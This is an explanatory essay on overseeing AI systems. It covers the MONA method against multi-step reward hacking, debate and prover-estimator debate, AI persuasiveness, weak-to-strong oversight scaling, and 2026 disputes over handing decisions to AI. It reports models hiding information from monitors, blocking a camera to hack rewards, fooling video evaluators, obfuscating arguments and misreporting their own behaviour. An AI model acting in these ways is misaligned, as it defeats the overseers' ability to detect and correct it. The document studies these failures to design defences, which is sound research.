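Farquhar and colleagues conclude that RL can teach a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor. But in one run they accidentally turned the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality into a reward, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the model to hide it.

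### A camera that could be blocked

The third experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step it took. The researchers wanted it to push in just one box. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both.

Blocking the camera earns an extra point, which is worthwhile unless it takes 100 or more extra steps. A game lasts at most 50 steps, so under ordinary RL the hack always increases the total reward.

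To simulate the overseer, the researchers worked out the best way to do the task as intended and calculated how promising each position was for an agent that continued in that way. They used these values as the approval. With MONA the agent pushed in one box, and as they let it optimise over more future steps, it became more likely to block the camera. In a version with a neural network, ordinary RL led to reward hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of games and no hacking. (These percentages come from Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, who calculated them from the original data without running the training again.)

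Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent unlearned the habit. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives, and doesn't just keep it from discovering the hack.

The overseer in this experiment was unusually good because its forecasts came from a perfect solution. When the researchers added a lot of random error to the forecasts, the MONA agent often failed at the task. Letting it optimise over somewhat more steps restored its performance without bringing back the hack. This safe range was wider in a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes. The researchers could find the range because they knew how many steps the hack took, but someone who doesn't know what the hack is can't know where the range ends.

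The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take hours. The researchers also tried a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled into normal bidding under both ordinary RL and MONA. Ordinary RL doesn't always find the hack, and when it doesn't, MONA has no advantage over it.

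### Where the forecast comes from

MONA protects against multi-step hacks only if the approval doesn't depend on what the system's actions achieve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | Rules out steps that only the AI system could follow up |
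| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI system carries on | Relies on the overseer's foresight |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will score well and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task themselves and uses the result | The system may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the AI system finish in a simulation and uses the result | Allows any hack that works in the simulation |
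| Waits for the real result | Becomes ordinary RL |

They think the second will often be the right choice, because people can usually judge a plan more easily than they can produce one.

The researchers tested something close to the fourth in the loan experiment. They had a copy of the model that they did not train make the decision, and used its result to reward the summary. The hack came back, as the trained model learned to write summaries in a tone that led the other model to treat the nationalities differently. Using a separate decision-maker was therefore not enough to make the approval independent of the outcome.

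Most overseers would have to rely on forecasts from a model trained on examples, because people can't rate millions of steps by hand. Heath tested this in the camera world. One classifier estimated the chance that a step would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

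This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. The second classifier also learned from examples of hacking, which required someone to know what the hack looked like, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody knows that.

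### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have earned an immediate reward with a single action, by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to be easier to detect than multi-step ones, and suggest combining MONA with better ways of judging individual actions.

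Developers decide what counts as a step. If an agent submits a thousand lines of code as one step, that step may contain all the preparation for a hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm. They say this could be a severe restriction for a very capable system.

A system can also earn approval by misleading its overseer. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp objects, with people judging its success from video. It learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. An overseer using the same video to predict how useful that movement would be would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could explain each action before the overseer rates it, which would help the overseer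 approve of more good actions. They warn that this could also make single-step hacking more likely, because a misleading explanation might earn approval too.

### Good plans that nobody can foresee

A system trained with MONA can still do better than people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the system will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always picks the action with the best prospects, while an expert sometimes acts out of habit or overlooks an option. If the approval instead reflects how well the best possible decision-maker would do after each action, the system will act perfectly.

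Both results depend on accurate forecasts, and the experts in Seoul misjudged the position after move 37. Farquhar and colleagues say the move would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce with MONA. A strong Go program could have approved it, but that program would have learned to forecast from the results of millions of games. Relying on forecasts learned this way is safe in Go, but elsewhere it gives up much of MONA's protection.

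In the earlier example of options A, B and C, suppose C is the first step of a plan that the overseer can't follow. The overseer therefore forecasts a value of only 0.30 for C, and the system chooses B, worth 0.52. MONA loses 0.28 if C is really worth 0.80, but avoids a loss of 0.42 if the score was wrong and C is worth 0.10. Ordinary RL does better on average if C has more than a 60% chance of being worth 0.80, close to the 58% threshold in the comparison with a perfect imitator.

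MONA treats the four kinds of unconsidered option differently:

- An option that people have dismissed gets little approval unless the overseer is willing to reconsider it.
- An option that nobody thought of, but that people can see is good once shown, gets approval. A KL penalty would count against taking a door off its hinges to move a sofa, but an overseer would see the point at once.
- An option that requires new concepts gets approval only after someone has taught the overseer those concepts.
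- An option that no human can understand gets none, however good it is.

The overseer approves each step separately and might see no use in one step of a strange plan, even if they would approve the plan after hearing all of it. In the chess puzzle, for example, AlphaZero's bishop move looked like a waste of time until a queen sacrifice several moves later.

### Advice for 2025, and for stronger systems

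Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it became catastrophic, so MONA's protection would not justify the loss of good strategies. They advised more monitoring instead, and published the method so that researchers could study its trade-offs before they needed it.

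They expected the balance to change as systems became more capable, particularly if models seemed able to copy themselves to other computers, because developers might then be unable to patch a system that had spread too widely or that resisted the patch. Even then, they described MONA as possibly necessary but not sufficient.

The 2026 evidence doesn't settle whether that time has come. Gray Swan's lowest rates suggest that developers can make recognisable cheating rare, but the tracker can't measure unrecognised cheating. Anthropic likewise reported only actions that someone eventually noticed. Many of these might have been single steps, such as using a route around a restriction as soon as the route appeared. MONA would have prevented those only if the overseer disapproved of them.

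Farquhar and colleagues say developers might need MONA sooner if even a low rate of disguised failures is intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. A bank that used a model to screen real loan applications could be in that position, because a biased summary could pass its monitor and lead the bank to refuse a loan it would otherwise have made.

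## Strategic advice that cannot be tested before it is followed

A bank that screens loans with an AI system makes thousands of similar decisions and can later count how many borrowers repaid. A government that asks an AI system for a long-term strategy may get one recommendation, follow it once and learn the result decades later. Unlike a Go player, it has no exact score to consult. It also can't run a randomised trial on a whole country, and it has no formal statement that a proof checker could verify.

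### A dam given away

Suppose a country gets most of its water from a river that rises in a neighbouring state, and the neighbour plans to divert part of the river to its own farms. For 30 years the country's diplomats have asked for a guaranteed share without success. An AI system advises the government to give the neighbour the country's largest hydroelectric dam permanently. The neighbour would then earn money from the water it lets flow downstream, and diverting water would reduce that income. Nobody has proposed this before.

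A plan to transfer ownership of a dam to a neighbouring country can be understood in a minute, but whether it is good depends on rainfall, electricity prices and the behaviour of several future governments. If the plan fails, the neighbour has no reason to give the dam back. People also disagree about what would count as success. Farmers want water in summer, the treasury wants revenue, and many citizens would object to foreign ownership whatever the benefits.

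The system's track record offers some reassurance, but only about advice of the same kind. Suppose the government has followed 200 of its earlier recommendations without a disaster. If 1.5% of such recommendations were disastrous, a clean run of 200 would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But those recommendations were about bus timetables and hospital budgets, with results within a year, and the more original a strategy is, the fewer of them resemble it. KataGo also had an excellent record until someone steered it into positions with large rings of stones.

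An explanation lets officials look for mistakes, such as using old rainfall figures or overlooking that the neighbour already has more electricity than it can sell. But a clearly explained plan can still fail, and the explanation may leave out what led the system to recommend it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

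The government can also ask a hydrologist, a treaty lawyer and an economist to review the plan. Suppose the plan rests on 40 claims and fails if any of them is false. If each claim the experts approve is 98% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Experts may also reject a good plan because it breaks a rule of their profession, as Go commentators would have rejected move 37.

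Mitchell and colleagues add that working with AI can make reviewers worse at reviewing. People are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. They pay less attention when they have to approve one request after another, and they lose skills they no longer practise. An official who last negotiated a treaty without AI ten years ago would be poorly prepared to judge this one. The government could avoid the first problem by asking its experts for their own proposals before showing them the system's.

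### Why "it convinced me" is weak evidence

Suppose the minister reads the system's report, questions the system for an hour and is convinced. How strongly this supports the plan depends on how often the system would have convinced the minister of a bad one.

Suppose good and bad plans are equally common. If a human adviser can convince the minister of 60% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, a plan that convinces the minister has a 75% chance of being good. If an AI adviser can convince the minister of 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, the chance is 53%. The minister learns less from being convinced by the AI adviser, even though it is better at arguing for good plans.

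These figures are invented, but there is now good evidence that AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

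The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write replies of about 50 words, as slowly as a person. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The limit cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

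Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The participants were paid volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and a minister with a staff and several months should do better. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later. A government could therefore wait a few months after hearing the system's case and see what its officials still believe. Waiting weakens the effect of hearing so many claims, but officials may also forget the good reasons they heard.

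### Debate between AI systems

A minister who can't find the flaws in a persuasive argument could ask another AI system to look for them. This is the idea behind debate, a method of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. A debate about the dam might go like this:

1. System A recommends giving away the dam, and predicts that farmers will get more water in summer as a result.
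2. System B objects that electricity sells for more in winter. The new owner would store the summer water and release it in winter, when farmers don't need it.
3. A replies that the draft treaty sets a minimum release for each summer month.
4. B replies that clause 14 lets the owner suspend releases for maintenance, with no time limit.
5. The judge reads clause 14 and decides which system is right about it. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and both systems learn from the result.

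The judge has to understand one clause instead of a 300-page report. The government could also add a time limit to the clause, so the plan may improve even when its defender loses.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a similar example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. After several exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses, and a person can look that up.

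This narrowing can be very fast. Suppose an argument has about a million steps and contains a mistake. If B can always say which half of the remaining steps contains it, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step, since 2^20 is about a million.

Debate relies on the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true of some problems, such as factoring a number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying. In a debate, the judge's job is easier still, because the opposing debater finds the mistake.

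This is less clearly true of strategy. A judge can read clause 14, but can't check whether the neighbour's government will respect it in 2040. If the debate narrows to that question, the judge has to forecast the answer, which may be no easier than planning the strategy.

Experiments give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions. A minister who questions one AI adviser is using consultancy. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

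### Flaws that neither side can find

B can only point out a mistake that it can find. A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing an easy question into hard ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can detect that A is wrong, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. B has to choose a false claim to attack, which means finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a number this large. If B picks a range that contains no factors, A wins.

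Something similar could happen with the dam. B might have good general reasons to think giving away a country's largest dam will end badly, while A offers thousands of small claims about prices, rainfall and politics. Each claim looks reasonable, and B can't say which one is wrong. Researchers have also seen obfuscated arguments arise unplanned in debate experiments.

One solution is to make A write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. B then no longer has to search for a hidden flaw, but A has to do far more work. In the programming example, A would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

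### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, in which B doesn't have to find the flaw. They call A the prover and B the estimator. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

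Suppose a false claim has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover's reward is the size of the estimator's error if it gets the direction right, and minus that amount if it gets it wrong. If it picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time, it will lose 0.9. Its average gain is

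0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw so well that it can't find it either.

An honest estimator can provably do this in general, using not much more computing than the prover. This requires dividing each claim into only a few subclaims, because each extra subclaim multiplies the estimator's work by more than eight.

The drawback is that an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little. An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims lead to only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim a chance of at most ε of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most

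ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies favour the drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. The plan to give away the dam fails if any of its 40 claims is false, so its ρ is 40. If each claim also has a 2% chance of being false, the plan's chance of failure could be as high as 80%.

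The method rejects a correct argument that is too unstable, because it can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, arguing that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. That is sensible, but the method, like MONA, can therefore lose good strategies. The government might ask the system for a plan that still works if several of its assumptions are wrong.

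The guarantee also requires the honest prover to be able to give the correct answer for every subclaim, but both systems may be unable to predict what a foreign government will do in 2040. The guarantee assumes that the human judgements are correct and that training leads the two systems to play the game well. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

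A debate can reach the right answer and still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may disclose information they shouldn't. In the debate about the dam, a system could truthfully mention the lowest offer the government would accept, and the neighbour might read the transcript.

### Weaker overseers of stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on a public site where people compare models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points.

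From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

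Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. A smaller gap in strength between models makes each check easier, but the method works only if every check succeeds. If each of five checks succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time.

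The games differed in which side benefited more from greater ability. In Debate, more capable models judged more accurately but were no more successful at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more, though mainly because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the harmful behaviour better.

The estimates don't measure the chance that oversight of a real system would fail, because the models were following instructions to act as opponents, the games were simple, and the overall figures come from lines fitted to the results. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, although two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. But the study gives reason to doubt that a chain of AI overseers will work just because each is only a little weaker than the next.

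### Is AI good at strategy?

The discussion so far assumes that the system's strategic advice might be much better than people's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

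People may trust an AI system's strategic advice because the system has succeeded in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can find very long arguments when a computer can check every step, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can predict how a neighbouring state will respond to a gift.

Expert reviewers can reject good work because it is unfamiliar, so their verdict doesn't establish what the agents can do. But if experts can't recognise good open-ended work, it is also hard to see what evidence would show that AI is already a superb strategist.

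Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests. They also argue that aligning AI systems is only one of the defences society needs, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand things going wrong, the most neglected. The country in the example might become more resilient by building reservoirs and planting crops that need less water, which would help whether or not the advice about the dam is good.

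### Trusting an adviser nobody can check

People already follow a lot of advice they can't check. A patient who agrees to an operation usually can't understand the surgeon's reasoning in detail, and a minister can't redo an engineer's calculations for a bridge. Refusing such advice also has risks. If the country rejects the plan for the dam and the neighbour diverts the river, farmers lose water they could have kept.

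Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of giving AI more authority use self-driving cars to make their case. They say people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person.

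The argument is strong for cars because they make millions of similar journeys, and anyone can count the crashes. The "demonstrably" condition is hard to meet for the dam because the country will sign one treaty, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without it.

The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks. A patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon with similar training, and a hospital can discipline a careless surgeon. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain that managers can delegate to people because the two sides share an understanding that the manager can check. An employee learns the values of a profession over years, can answer when asked why something matters, and can change course after a conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent does not reliably offer any of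 this.

People affected by a decision also need a way to contest it. A farmer who expects to lose water can challenge a minister's reasons in court or at an election. If the minister's only reason is that the system recommended the plan and is usually right, the farmer has nothing specific to dispute. A second AI system could argue the farmer's side, but the farmer and the court might not be able to check that argument either.

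Mistakes may be impossible to undo, and the total risk grows with each decision. If each irreversible strategy has an independent 10% chance of disaster, a government that follows seven of them has about a 52% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.9^7).

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much decision-making people should give to AI. Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

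Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

According to Castro's Newsweek article, Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements.

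Amodei's distinction is useful, but strategic advice falls between its two categories. The system in the example only writes a report, and an elected government signs the treaty. But if ministers can't judge the advice and always accept it, the system is in effect deciding the country's policy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. That could happen without anyone formally handing over power.

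Some people expect a handover without wanting one. In a lecture that OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people agree it is inevitable, not that it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one was better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the optimistic versions of this future leave people little room to determine their own lives.

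In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a middle course. They called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits would make strategic advice easier to check, because overseers generally do worse as the gap between them and the system grows.

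A limit on AI models needs a measure of their ability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own private code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76.

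Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' figures aren't comparable because each company tests its models on its own code. Perplexity also doesn't measure abilities that a model gains later. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward strategies nobody has considered, and it is harder to oversee than the rest of training.

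Kaplan's post raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside AI companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks. Without such checks, each company would report its own results on tests that nobody else can see.

### Reversible steps and small trials

A government can follow the advice in a limited way. It could lease the dam to the neighbour for five years, or first try the idea with a small dam on another river.

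Suppose that giving the dam away would gain the country $10 billion if the plan is good and cost it $30 billion if the plan is bad. The gift is worthwhile on average only if the plan has more than a 75% chance of being good. If a lease would gain $2 billion or lose $1 billion, it is worthwhile on average when that chance is above one in three. A lease also gives the government evidence before it commits itself.

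The trial will give imperfect evidence. The neighbour might behave well for five years because it hopes to get the dam permanently. Or it might keep digging its canals because a short lease gives it little reason to abandon them. The trial would then fail even though the permanent gift would have worked. Some strategies succeed only because nobody can back out, so a reversible trial cannot fully test them.

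The government can learn more by asking for forecasts before it starts. The system might predict that the summer flow at the border will stay above 300 cubic metres a second in at least four of the five years. A critic of the plan should make a forecast too. If both expect a high flow during the lease, the government can't learn who is right by observing one, so it should look for something on which their forecasts differ.

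The country can also decide in advance when to stop following the advice. Baum and colleagues recommend deciding, before an AI agent acts, what rules and limits it must follow and when it must call in a person, then revising these after inspecting what it did. They developed this for agents that take many small actions, such as answering someone's letters, but a lease could use similar conditions. For example, the dam might return to the country if the summer flow stays below an agreed level for two months. A treaty lawyer can check whether that clause is enforceable without knowing whether the system's forecasts for 2040 are right.
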